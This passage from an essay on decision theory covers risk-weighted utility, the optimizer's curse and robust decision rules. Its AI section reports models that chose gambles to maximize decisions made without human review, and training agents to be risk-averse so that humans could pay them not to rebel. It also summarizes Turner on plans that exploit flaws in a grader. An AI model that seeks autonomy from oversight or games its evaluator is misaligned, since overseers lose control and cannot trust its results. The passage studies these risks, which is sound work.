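2. Her utilities are therefore the numbers whose expectation ranks gambles as she does.
3. If she rejects the gamble with the highest expected value, her utilities differ from the values used to calculate it.
4. So an agent that accepts the gamble on her behalf has a misspecified objective.

If no worlds has a utility of 0, her refusal implies that two worlds have less than 1.96 (1/0.51) times the utility of one. She may still believe that two worlds are exactly twice as good as one, because on this view her utilities also reflect her attitude to risk. An agent that takes the bet for her makes the same kind of error as the river council made with the broken wall.

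This reply defends the misspecification view, but it makes a perfect objective harder to write. If she is unsure about the 51% bet, she can't use her utilities to decide, since her answer partly determines them. She can still check her answer against her other choices, because a single utility function has to fit them all.

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the first premise. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak argues that how much someone values outcomes is one matter and how she weighs good possibilities against bad ones is another. Two people could have the same utilities and rationally choose different gambles. Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, scores a gamble P as

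$$REU(P) = \sum_x \left[r(P_{\ge x}) - r(P_{>x})\right] u(x)$$

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x, $P_{\ge x}$ is the probability of getting something at least as good as x, and $P_{>x}$ is the probability of getting something better. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p, bad outcomes get extra weight.

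Suppose that the river town can't get the wetland and has to choose between the wall, which is worth 100 with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise 0, and the repairs, which are worth 55 for certain. Expected utility favours the wall by 60 to 55. If the council's risk function is r(p) = p², the wall scores

$$[0.6^2 - 0] \times 100 + [1 - 0.6^2] \times 0 = 36$$

The repairs still score 55, so the council should choose them. With the same risk function, the planner can value two worlds exactly twice as much as one and still decline to bet. The bet scores 0.51² × 2 = 0.52, while keeping her world scores 1. She would accept only if her chance of winning were above about 71%.

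If Buchak is right, an agent that maximizes expected utility will sometimes choose wrongly even if its objective gives every outcome the correct utility. The argument that nothing beats the optimum depends on a gamble's true worth being its expected utility, which Buchak denies. Buchak's agent still maximizes, since it picks the gamble with the highest risk-weighted score, so this isn't an argument against maximizing in general. Risk weighting also doesn't prevent fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas note that a prize y with probability p scores r(p)u(y), which still has no upper limit if u has none. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion, so the prize only has to be larger.

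The main objection to Buchak is that such preferences can change as events unfold, even when nothing surprising happens. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the government will pay for a flood barrier worth 100. If it refuses, the town will choose between the wall and the repairs. Before the announcement, the council compares two plans:

| If the government refuses | Possible results | Risk-weighted score |
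|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | 100 with probability 0.92, otherwise 0 | 84.6 |
| Repair the bank | 100 with probability 0.8, otherwise 55 | 83.8 |

The council therefore plans to build the wall. But if the government refuses, the council will score the wall at 36 and the repairs at 55, and will want to switch to the repairs. Because it knows this in advance, it would rather commit to the wall before the announcement than wait to hear it, even though it would lose nothing by waiting.

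An expected-utility maximizer never has this problem, because the 80% chance of a barrier adds the same expected utility to both plans, so it can't affect which is better. A defender of Buchak can say that the council should evaluate whole plans and stick to the one it chose, but then the council has to build a wall that it thinks, at that point, is the worse option. The two sides also disagree about more than words, because the orthodox view can't justify preferring the wall beforehand and the repairs afterwards, whatever utilities it assigns to the outcomes.

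### The risk attitudes of AI agents

An AI agent that handles someone's money or health also needs an attitude to risk. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) cites *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) for the idea that an agent is misaligned with its user if it is too bold or too cautious on the user's behalf. By that standard, an agent can know exactly which outcomes its user prefers and still be misaligned.

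Risk aversion might also limit the harm from an AI that has the wrong goals. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, build on a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill to make AI agents risk-averse about resources, so that humans can afford to pay them to cooperate. The agent's utility for x dollars is

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

Suppose a rebellion has a 10% chance of gaining an AI $1 billion and otherwise gains nothing. A risk-neutral AI would want $100 million to give up the attempt, while an AI with this utility function would settle for about $10.54. The function is also extremely timid, since it ranks a sure $500 above a 99% chance of any sum, however large.

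In September 2026, Dhoot and colleagues reported training four open-weight models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to have this attitude. They wrote a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave it to a frozen copy of each model. They then trained the model itself, without the constitution in its prompt, to respond as that copy would to 960 open-ended situations. None of these situations used the format of the later test, a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities. They tried twelve versions of the constitution. The table shows how often the models chose the option that the target utility function favours, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

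| Model | Before training | After training with the best constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% |

The Qwen models improved much less on this test. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by describing probabilities in words or having the model act through a software tool, the best Qwen models made the favoured choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the menu format did so only 46% to 57% of the time. With Gemma, direct training worked as well or better. General ability hardly changed on any of the four.

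As a side effect of training, all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%, depending on the constitution. The best-scoring version of Gemma-4-31B also became too cautious. It rejected all 64 gambles in a test where the target function slightly favoured accepting each one, despite training on a constitution that warned against timidity. A high score on the main test therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the intended degree of risk aversion.

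Mikaelson and colleagues measured the risk attitudes that models already have. In their November 2026 benchmark, a model chooses between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and the researchers vary the sure amount until the model switches. When the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, the switching point for OpenAI's full-size models rose from about 7.6 tokens with GPT-4.1 to about 9.5 with GPT-5.6. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. In six of the seven model families compared across generations, the newer model chose the higher expected value more often. The older models could usually calculate it too, but details of the situation more often overrode the result in their choices.

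However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. When a gamble's expected value was $10, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, while Claude Sonnet 5 would accept a guaranteed amount 10% below the expected value. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would accept about 8% less than the expected value, and Claude Sonnet 5 would accept 24% less. Their choices violate Wilkinson's premise about scale, as people's choices often do. A developer who tests an agent only with small sums may therefore misjudge how it will handle large ones.

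Claude Opus 5 was the main exception to the trend. In one scenario, it chose a guarantee of making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over an even chance of making 80 or 10, and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the same gamble over a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averaged 45. They treated the number of independent decisions as something to maximize, although nobody had told them that more autonomy was better. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, out of their main analysis because it refused so many of the questions.

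All of these gambles had even odds, so the benchmark doesn't show how the models would treat a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize. It also doesn't show whether a cautious model assigns less utility to large gains or has a separate aversion to risk, as Buchak's theory allows. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to separate the two. A developer who wants to correct an agent's caution would need to know the cause to decide whether to change the agent's utilities or the rule for combining them.

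## Estimation error under a correct objective

Unlike the planner who bet worlds, who knew her exact odds, most planners have to estimate theirs. Even when their objective is right, this exposes them to the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be worth less than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

An option's true value here means the expected utility that an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. An estimate might come from a $50,000 study when calculating the true value would cost millions.

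### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Suppose a planner must choose among three options that are all truly worth 0. The planner's estimate of each is its true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. A planner who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten.

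The general result needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option i and $x_i$ its estimate, and suppose each estimate is unbiased, so that it would average $v_i$ over many repetitions of the study. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

$$x_c - v_c \;\ge\; x_c - v_b \;\ge\; x_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimate of b is unbiased. So the planner's disappointment, the left-hand side, averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the best option is certain to get the highest estimate.

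Estimation errors do less damage when the options share them. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and choosing the option with the higher estimate leads to an average disappointment of 0.5. If the errors are always the same for both options, as they might be when two plans for an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil it holds, the average disappointment is zero.

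Disappointment also shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's paper included a figure for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a simulation error made the disappointment look much too small. Their 2007 correction gives the right numbers.

| Δ | Disappointment in the 2006 paper | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
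| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The old numbers are still in circulation. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the original figure.

A planner can be disappointed by the result and still have chosen well. When Δ is 1, a planner who picks the option with the highest estimate expects about 1.22 and gets about 0.68 on average, while someone who picks at random gets 0. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a 2026 blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse*, that the decisions may be fine and the error is in the forecast of how well they will turn out. A planner who only wants an unbiased forecast can commission a second, independent study of the chosen option, since the errors in the first study don't affect the second.

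### Correcting estimates with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the planner believed about the option's value before the study. Suppose her prior for an option is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate x has normal noise with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of the true value v, given the estimate, is proportional to

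$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-m)^2}{2s^2}-\frac{(x-v)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The exponent is quadratic in v, so this is another normal distribution, and its mean lies where the exponent is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − v)/σ² = (v − m)/s², and solving for v gives the adjusted estimate:

$$\hat v = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)m, \qquad \alpha = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

The noisier the estimate, the closer the adjusted value is to the prior mean. If the prior and the noise model are right, the adjustment removes the curse. The original estimates were unbiased for given true values, but the planner has to choose knowing only the estimates. The adjusted value is the average true value given what she knows, so the option she picks is worth, on average, exactly its adjusted value.

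If every option has the same m, s and σ, the adjustment does not change the ranking, because it applies one increasing function to all the estimates. She picks the same option but expects less from it. The ranking can change only if the options differ in their noise or their priors. Suppose engineers are comparing two flood barriers, and the true values of such designs have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

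| Design | Estimate | Noise (σ) | α | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 70 | 5 | 0.8 | 66 |
| Novel | 80 | 10 | 0.5 | 65 |

The novel design has the higher estimate, but the familiar one is the better choice.

In cases like this, ranking designs by their unadjusted estimates leads to worse choices. Suppose the engineers estimate the value of ten familiar designs with noise of 5 and ten speculative ones with noise of 20, all drawn from the same prior. The familiar design with the highest estimate is worth about 64 on average. The top speculative design is worth only about 57 on average, but its estimate averages 84 and is usually the highest of all twenty. Engineers who trust their raw estimates would therefore do better choosing from the familiar designs alone.

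A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) built a small demonstration with ten boxes of coins. One box held 50 coins and the other nine held 45 each. The label on the 50-coin box was exact, but the other labels had random errors of up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of them was 60. Choosing the box with the highest label would therefore yield 45 coins instead of 50.

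### When the prior or the noise model is wrong

The remedy moves the problem to the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the planner is supposed to get one. In the example of the two barriers, the familiar design wins if the true values of designs have a standard deviation of 10. If it is 20, the adjusted estimates are 69 and 74, and the novel design wins. The switch comes at about 11.2, and few engineers could say with any confidence which side of that figure they were on. (Near the switch a wrong choice costs little, because the two adjusted estimates are almost equal.)

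Planners can base a prior on past results, but they usually have records only of the projects they went ahead with. *Naive Calibration* (2022) models an entrepreneur who accepts projects whose estimates pass a threshold and then compares the estimates with the results. Her estimates are unbiased across all projects, but her selection makes those of the accepted projects look inflated. She responds by raising the threshold, which makes the apparent bias worse, so she raises it again and grows more and more conservative.

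A rough correction for the curse can be much better than no correction. If the noise is larger than the spread of true values, α is below one half, and shrinking the estimates towards the right mean by any amount gives a smaller average squared error than leaving them alone. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019) is therefore too pessimistic in claiming that correcting without perfect information only shifts the distortion from the estimates to the corrections.

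A wrong assumption about the shape of the noise is more dangerous. Suppose the engineers' estimates usually have noise of 5, but one study in a hundred contains a blunder that raises the noise to 100. An estimate of 70 still implies a true value of about 66, but an estimate of 95 implies only about 59, because there is a 77% chance that it comes from a blunder. A higher estimate can therefore imply a lower true value, so the correct adjustment changes the ranking even though every option has the same prior and the same noise distribution.

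| Design chosen | Its average estimate | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate of ten | 70 | 63 |
| Highest estimate of a million | 437 | 54 |
| Highest correctly adjusted estimate of a million | 84 | 75 |

Searching a million designs instead of ten makes the result worse, even though the objective is exact. Shrinking every estimate by the normal formula wouldn't help, because the designs would stay in the same order. A human engineer would dismiss an estimate of 437, but only because she has a prior and suspects a mistake. An agent that reasons the same way can use the same million estimates to find a design worth about 75.

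A planner can also be too sceptical of high estimates. If a few options are enormously better than the rest and large errors are rare, most of the very high estimates are accurate, and a planner who distrusts them will reject her best options.

### Evidence from investing

Portfolio choice is an unusually good test case because researchers can state an investor's objective exactly and then see how well she does by maximizing it. In 1952 Harry Markowitz derived the best way to divide wealth among risky assets for an investor who cares only about the mean and variance of her return. To use his formula, she has to estimate every asset's expected return and variance, and the covariance of every pair of assets, from past data.

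In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 portfolio-optimizing models, many of them designed to cope with estimation error, with the rule of putting an equal share of wealth into each asset. They tested each model on seven datasets, using returns that had not gone into its estimates. No model consistently beat equal weighting by Sharpe ratio (the average return above the riskless rate divided by its standard deviation), certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return that the investor would accept instead), or turnover. They calculated that, for assets resembling the US stock market, the optimizing models would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

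An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how a small error turns into a large loss. Suppose two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula gives a portfolio with 635% of her wealth in that asset and a 535% short position in the other. Real data produced even more extreme positions. On a dataset of US industry sectors, Markowitz's rule had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when it used the whole history in hindsight. Without hindsight, its ratio was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal weighting.

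Bayesian shrinkage helped less than theory might suggest. One standard version did worse than equal weighting in all but one of the datasets in the draft's main comparison. It moved the portfolio away from the raw optimum, but not nearly far enough. Rules that ignored estimated returns and used only the covariances did better, which fits the draft's finding that errors in expected returns account for most of the lost performance.

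The replies disagree about the cause. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the practice of estimating expected returns from short, recent samples, which often gives implausible numbers. They find that optimized portfolios usually perform better with longer samples, or even with simple but plausible assumptions. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, find that an investor with modest forecasting ability gains substantially from optimizing.

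Some rules may appear to beat equal weighting only because of the datasets they were tested on. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li warns that comparisons on a few datasets can suffer from selection bias, and therefore uses many datasets to test 13 rules that earlier papers had reported as beating equal weighting. Choosing a rule because it did best on a few datasets is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

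Gelmini and Uberti repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (2024). More rules beat equal weighting than before, but none did so on every dataset. Markowitz's unadjusted rule had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weighting on one set of 24 US portfolios (0.42 against 0.19) but a lower one on a set of industry portfolios (0.06 against 0.22).

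*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that equal weighting can beat the estimated optimum and still be far from the true one. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou show theoretically that the usual estimated strategies fall short of the best possible Sharpe ratio when there are many assets relative to the data. With few assets, they find that combining equal weighting with an estimated rule can outperform equal weighting alone. So the estimates contain useful information, but investors lose money by relying on them too much.

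### Plans that fool their own evaluator

In these examples, selection happens to pick up errors that already exist. An AI system that can generate its own plans might seek out errors much more effectively. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner discusses designs with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, so they train the actor to find plans for which the grader predicts as many diamonds as possible. The actor then aims for a high prediction. A plan that leads to many diamonds would achieve this, but so would a plan that exploits a flaw in the grader and leads to none. An actor that searches well enough will find such flaws.

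Turner illustrates the difference with two imaginary children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other cares about working hard. Only the first has a reason to look for ways to fool his mother. Turner concludes that developers should abandon every scheme that motivates an AI to get high scores from a grader, however clever the grader is. Turner also thinks it very unlikely that anyone will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence.

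By the definitions used here, the first child's objective is misspecified, because his mother's judgment is a proxy for hard work. The second child has the right objective but can still make mistakes. A commenter imagined him reading a popular book about neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner accepts that this could happen but replies that the child isn't looking for such errors.

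That answer depends on how the child searches for plans. If he considered every possible plan and chose the one with the highest predicted amount of hard work, he would tend to choose the plan he most overrated, in effect fooling himself without meaning to. Turner also objects to searching all possible plans because it forces the agent to evaluate the inputs most likely to mislead it. He recommends that the agent first choose which plans are worth thinking about. Only this second objection applies to an agent with a perfect objective.

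The right objective still matters once the agent discovers the error. An agent that optimizes for diamonds will drop a plan when it learns that its prediction was wrong, and has a reason to improve its predictions, whereas an agent that optimizes for high predictions has no reason to do either.

### Where the fault lies

Because of the optimizer's curse, more optimization pressure can make the expected result worse even when the objective is exact. With the blunder-prone estimates, a wider search lowers the expected value from 63 to 54, although the values assigned to outcomes are already correct.

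The fault is in the agent's beliefs, because it treats a noisy estimate as the expected value given everything it knows. Once it adjusts its estimates correctly, no other rule using the same information can do better on average than maximizing. A planner who doubts a spectacular estimate should therefore adjust it to reflect her doubts, and can then maximize as usual.

Unbiased estimation errors cancel out on average if an agent picks options at random, but they become harmful when it picks the option that looks best. The harm can grow with the number of options. Fully correcting for this also requires the agent to know how often it makes large errors on plans unlike any it has tested. It may have no good way to find out, which gives it a reason to search less widely even when its objective is perfect.

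Accepting an adequate option doesn't avoid the curse. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, points out that the same overvaluation occurs when someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Suppose again that every option is truly worth 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A satisficer who accepts the first option with an estimate above 1 expects 1.53 on average, so she is almost exactly as disappointed as someone who picks the best-looking of ten.

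She may still get a better option than a maximizer who trusts raw estimates. If the engineers accept the first barrier with an estimate above 70, the design they choose has, on average, an estimate of about 82 and a true value of about 68. That is 14 points less than they expected, but better than the 54 that the other engineers got by choosing the highest estimate among a million designs. They would do better still, with a true value of 75, if they allowed for blunders in the estimates and then maximized. If blunders never happened, however, picking the highest of a million estimates would yield a design worth about 93, and using the threshold instead would yield one more than 20 points worse.

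## Brittleness and robust decision rules

A prior protects a planner only against errors that her model allows for. Engineers who doubt their estimates may still take other things for granted, such as how hard a motor pushes or where fires start. A design is brittle if its performance drops sharply when the world differs slightly from the model used to choose it, and this can happen even when the objective is exact. Economists also call a wrong model "misspecified", but here that word applies only to objectives, so "model error" is clearer.

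### An optimal controller with no safety margin

An autopilot repeatedly measures an aircraft's motion and adjusts the controls to correct it. A standard way to design such a controller is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It assumes that the system responds linearly, that the noise is normally distributed, and that the objective is to minimize the expected value of a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. Under these assumptions, engineers can calculate the optimal controller. It consists of a filter, which estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, and a regulator, which acts on the estimate.

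Engineers already knew that when the regulator can measure the state directly, it keeps the system stable even if the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out its commands) is only about half as strong as the model assumes. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle proved that no guarantee of this kind holds when the regulator has to rely on a filter to estimate the state.

Doyle's counterexample is a system with two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let m be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model, so that m = 1 if the model is exact. The system can be stable only if

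$$m < 1+\frac{1}{fd}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

Here q is the weight on errors relative to control effort, and σ is the intensity of the noise that disturbs the system. If both are 1, an actuator 5.6% stronger or 8% weaker than expected makes the system unstable, so that small deviations grow without limit. The controller tolerates only 0.7% of extra strength if both are 100, and only 0.01% if both are 10,000.

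The controller is exactly optimal in every case. The expected cost averages over the noise but is computed with m fixed at 1, so it does not penalize a controller that would fail at m = 1.01.

The proof shows that optimal controllers aren't guaranteed to be robust, not that they are usually fragile. In Doyle's example, the noise disturbs both state variables equally. If the designers keep q at 1 but pretend that enormous noise enters through the actuator alone, they get a controller that still works when the actuator is anywhere from 0.47 to 167 times as strong as expected. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise for this purpose. The resulting controller is optimal for the fictitious noise and therefore suboptimal for the real noise.

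A simple controller tuned by rule of thumb also does well here, since it tolerates any actuator with more than a third of the expected strength. But a design that is robust to one error may still be brittle to another. A delay of 0.08 seconds would destabilize this controller, compared with 0.13 seconds for the optimal controller with q and σ at 1.

### Forests tuned to expected sparks

Doyle later worked with the physicist Jean Carlson on a more general account of brittleness. Their paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* models a forest as a 32-by-32 grid of cells, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands on one cell, and if that cell holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards.

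If trees are placed at random, the yield rises with density until about 59% of the cells are full. Beyond that point, most trees belong to one connected cluster that a single spark can destroy. Carlson and Doyle did much better with a program that added trees one at a time, placing each where it would most raise the expected yield, given how likely sparks were in each cell. The program left lines of empty cells as firebreaks and reached yields above 0.9.

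The optimized design put most of the firebreaks where sparks were likely and left large unbroken stands of trees where sparks were rare. Carlson and Doyle call this state highly optimized tolerance. A forest in this state copes well with the sparks its designer expected but is extremely sensitive to flaws and surprises. One tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start landing uniformly on a forest designed for a concentrated pattern, large fires become more common than small ones.

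A simpler forest shows the size of the effect. Suppose the forester can build enough firebreaks to divide the forest into 20 patches, and each fire burns one patch. The west and east halves are equal in area, but 99% of sparks land in the west. The best layout has 18 patches in the west and 2 in the east.

| Layout | Expected loss if 99% of sparks land in the west | Expected loss if sparks land evenly |
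|---|---|---|
| 18 patches west, 2 east | 3.0% | 13.9% |
| 10 patches west, 10 east | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The tuned layout does two percentage points better if the forester is right about where the sparks land, but nearly nine points worse if they land evenly.

*Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents this mixture of robustness and fragility as an inevitable feature of complex designed systems. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that networks with linear dynamics face a similar trade-off between robustness to changes in their connections and efficiency at tasks such as transmitting information, and cannot maximize both. Neither result implies that making a system robust must greatly reduce its performance.

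*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) argues that maximizing the average yield of a model forest is hazardous even if the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks land as expected, because very large fires are still too common. The paper replaces yield with utility functions that penalize large losses more than proportionally. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, this removed the risk of losing the entire forest and lowered the average yield only slightly, from 0.904 to 0.900 with one function and to 0.888 with a more cautious one.

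Newman and colleagues mainly criticize the forester's attitude to risk. If losing the whole forest is more than twice as bad as losing half of it, a forester who maximizes average yield has a misspecified objective. They also conjecture that the cautious layouts would better withstand flaws and unexpected sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. If so, caution about losses would also protect against model error.

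### Three barriers and two doubtful assumptions

Robust decision rules choose options that perform acceptably across many models, rather than the option that is best under one. To compare the main rules, suppose a town must choose one of three flood barriers. The tuned barrier is optimized for the engineers' assumptions, the padded barrier has spare strength, and the earth bank barely depends on the assumptions. Storms may be heavier than the engineers assumed, and the ground may be softer. The table gives the true utilities.

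| Barrier | Both assumptions hold | Only storms are worse | Only ground is softer | Both assumptions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Padded | 85 | 65 | 70 | 50 |
| Earth bank | 60 | 55 | 60 | 55 |

The engineers think each assumption has an independent 10% chance of failing. The expected utilities are then 90 for the tuned barrier, 81.5 for the padded one and 59.5 for the bank. If the engineers are right, the town should build the tuned barrier. The council accepts the utilities of the outcomes but doubts the 10% estimate.

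### Maxmin expected utility and minimax regret

One response is to consider a whole set C of probability distributions and score each option f by its expected utility under the worst of them:

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C} E_p[u(f)]$$

This is maxmin expected utility. Suppose the council admits any forecast that gives each assumption a 5% to 30% chance of failing. Every barrier does worst when both assumptions have a 30% chance of failing. The tuned barrier then scores 70, the padded one 74.5 and the bank 58.5, so the town builds the padded barrier.

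Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule in 1989 from conditions on preferences, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived expected utility. They weakened the independence condition so that it applies only when the option mixed into both of the options being compared has the same value however the world turns out. They also added uncertainty aversion, the condition that someone who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either.

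A puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows why someone might have such preferences. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits these choices, because red and black would each have to be less likely than one half. A maxmin chooser who thinks the share of red could be anything from 30% to 70% values a bet on either colour as if it had a 30% chance of winning. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, she has a 50% chance whatever the urn contains, so she prefers this mixture to either bet.

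Minimax regret doesn't need probabilities. The regret of an option in a given state of the world is the gap between its value and the value of the best option in that state. The rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_f \max_s \left[\max_g u(g,s)-u(f,s)\right]$$

The tuned barrier's largest regret is 55, which occurs when both assumptions fail and the bank would have been better. The bank's largest regret is 40, which occurs when both assumptions hold. The padded barrier is never more than 15 below the best choice, so the rule picks it.

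Minimax regret can also choose between options when the maxmin rule cannot. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, point out that if every option could lead to the worst possible result, all options have the same minimum and the maxmin rule cannot choose between them. If the council also considered a flood so large that every barrier would be worth 0, the maxmin rule would rank all three equally. Every barrier would have zero regret in that flood, so minimax regret would still favour the padded barrier.

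Foresters use a version of this rule. *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (2026) looks for combinations of management methods that minimize the greatest relative regret across outcomes ranging from no fire to highly severe fires.

### A penalty for model error

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed starting from one best-guess distribution q and giving other distributions less influence the further they are from it:

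$$V(f)=\min_p \left\{E_p[u(f)]+\theta R(p\,\|\,q)\right\}$$

R is the relative entropy, the average of log(p/q) under p, which is zero when p equals q and grows as they diverge. We can picture an opponent who chooses p to make the option look bad but is penalized for any departure from q. The parameter θ measures trust in q. When θ is infinite, the opponent must choose p equal to q, and the rule reduces to expected utility.

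With θ = 20, against the tuned barrier, the opponent raises the chance of heavier storms from 10% to 69% and the chance of softer ground from 10% to 45%. The barrier's expected utility falls to 40.5, and the penalty adds back 28.2, for a score of 68.8 after rounding. The padded barrier gives the opponent less to exploit, so the two chances rise only to 23% and 19%, and the barrier scores 79.7. The bank scores 59.4.

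If we solve for the opponent's best p, the formula becomes

$$V(f)=-\theta \log E_q\left[e^{-u(f)/\theta}\right]$$

So the rule ranks barriers the same way as someone who trusted the engineers' 10% completely but had the risk-averse utility function −exp(−u/θ). Dhoot and colleagues trained AI agents to have a utility function of this form. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) shows that in a broad class of control problems, making the controller more risk-averse, slanting its beliefs, or adding a hostile opponent can produce the same decisions. This makes Newman and colleagues' conjecture about cautious forests more plausible, though their utility functions have a different form.

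The equivalence fails, however, when some gambles have known odds and others do not. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) explains that this rule scores gambles with known odds by ordinary expected utility and applies the penalty only when the odds are unknown. If a prize has a utility of 100 and θ is 100, a bet with a known 50% chance of winning is worth 50. A bet with unknown odds is worth about 38, even if the best guess is still a 50% chance. An ordinary risk-averse person would value the two bets equally.

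Maxmin expected utility assumes that the admitted set contains the right model. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption by also considering models outside the set, with a penalty for their distance from it. Suppose the council keeps its range of 5% to 30% but also fears, with θ = 20, that no forecast in the range is correct. The tuned barrier's score falls from 70 to about 24, while the padded barrier's falls only from 74.5 to about 67.

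### Budgets, horizons and quantiles

Engineers often face hundreds of uncertain numbers instead of two uncertain assumptions. In robust optimization, they give each number a nominal value and a maximum error, and look for a solution that remains acceptable throughout the resulting set. Protecting against every number being at its worst at once is usually very expensive. The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim therefore introduced a budget Γ, the number of errors the solution must withstand at the same time. If an option has a nominal value of $v_0$ and loses $d_j$ when assumption j fails, its score is

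$$v_0-\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\;\sum_{j\in S}d_j$$

where S is a set of failed assumptions.

| Failures to withstand (Γ) | Tuned | Padded | Earth bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 65 | 55 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 55 |

Bertsimas and Sim use "the price of robustness" to mean the nominal value that a designer gives up. Here the town gives up 15 to withstand one failure, by building the padded barrier, and 40 to withstand two.

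When many numbers are uncertain, a modest budget is enough to make a shortfall unlikely. If n errors are independent and symmetric, a budget of Γ limits the chance that a result falls short of the guaranteed score to at most exp(−Γ²/2n). With 100 uncertain numbers, a budget of about 30 keeps this chance near 1%, because most of the errors are very unlikely to be bad at once. With fewer than ten, the formula gives 1% only for a budget larger than the number of errors, so it isn't useful for the barriers.

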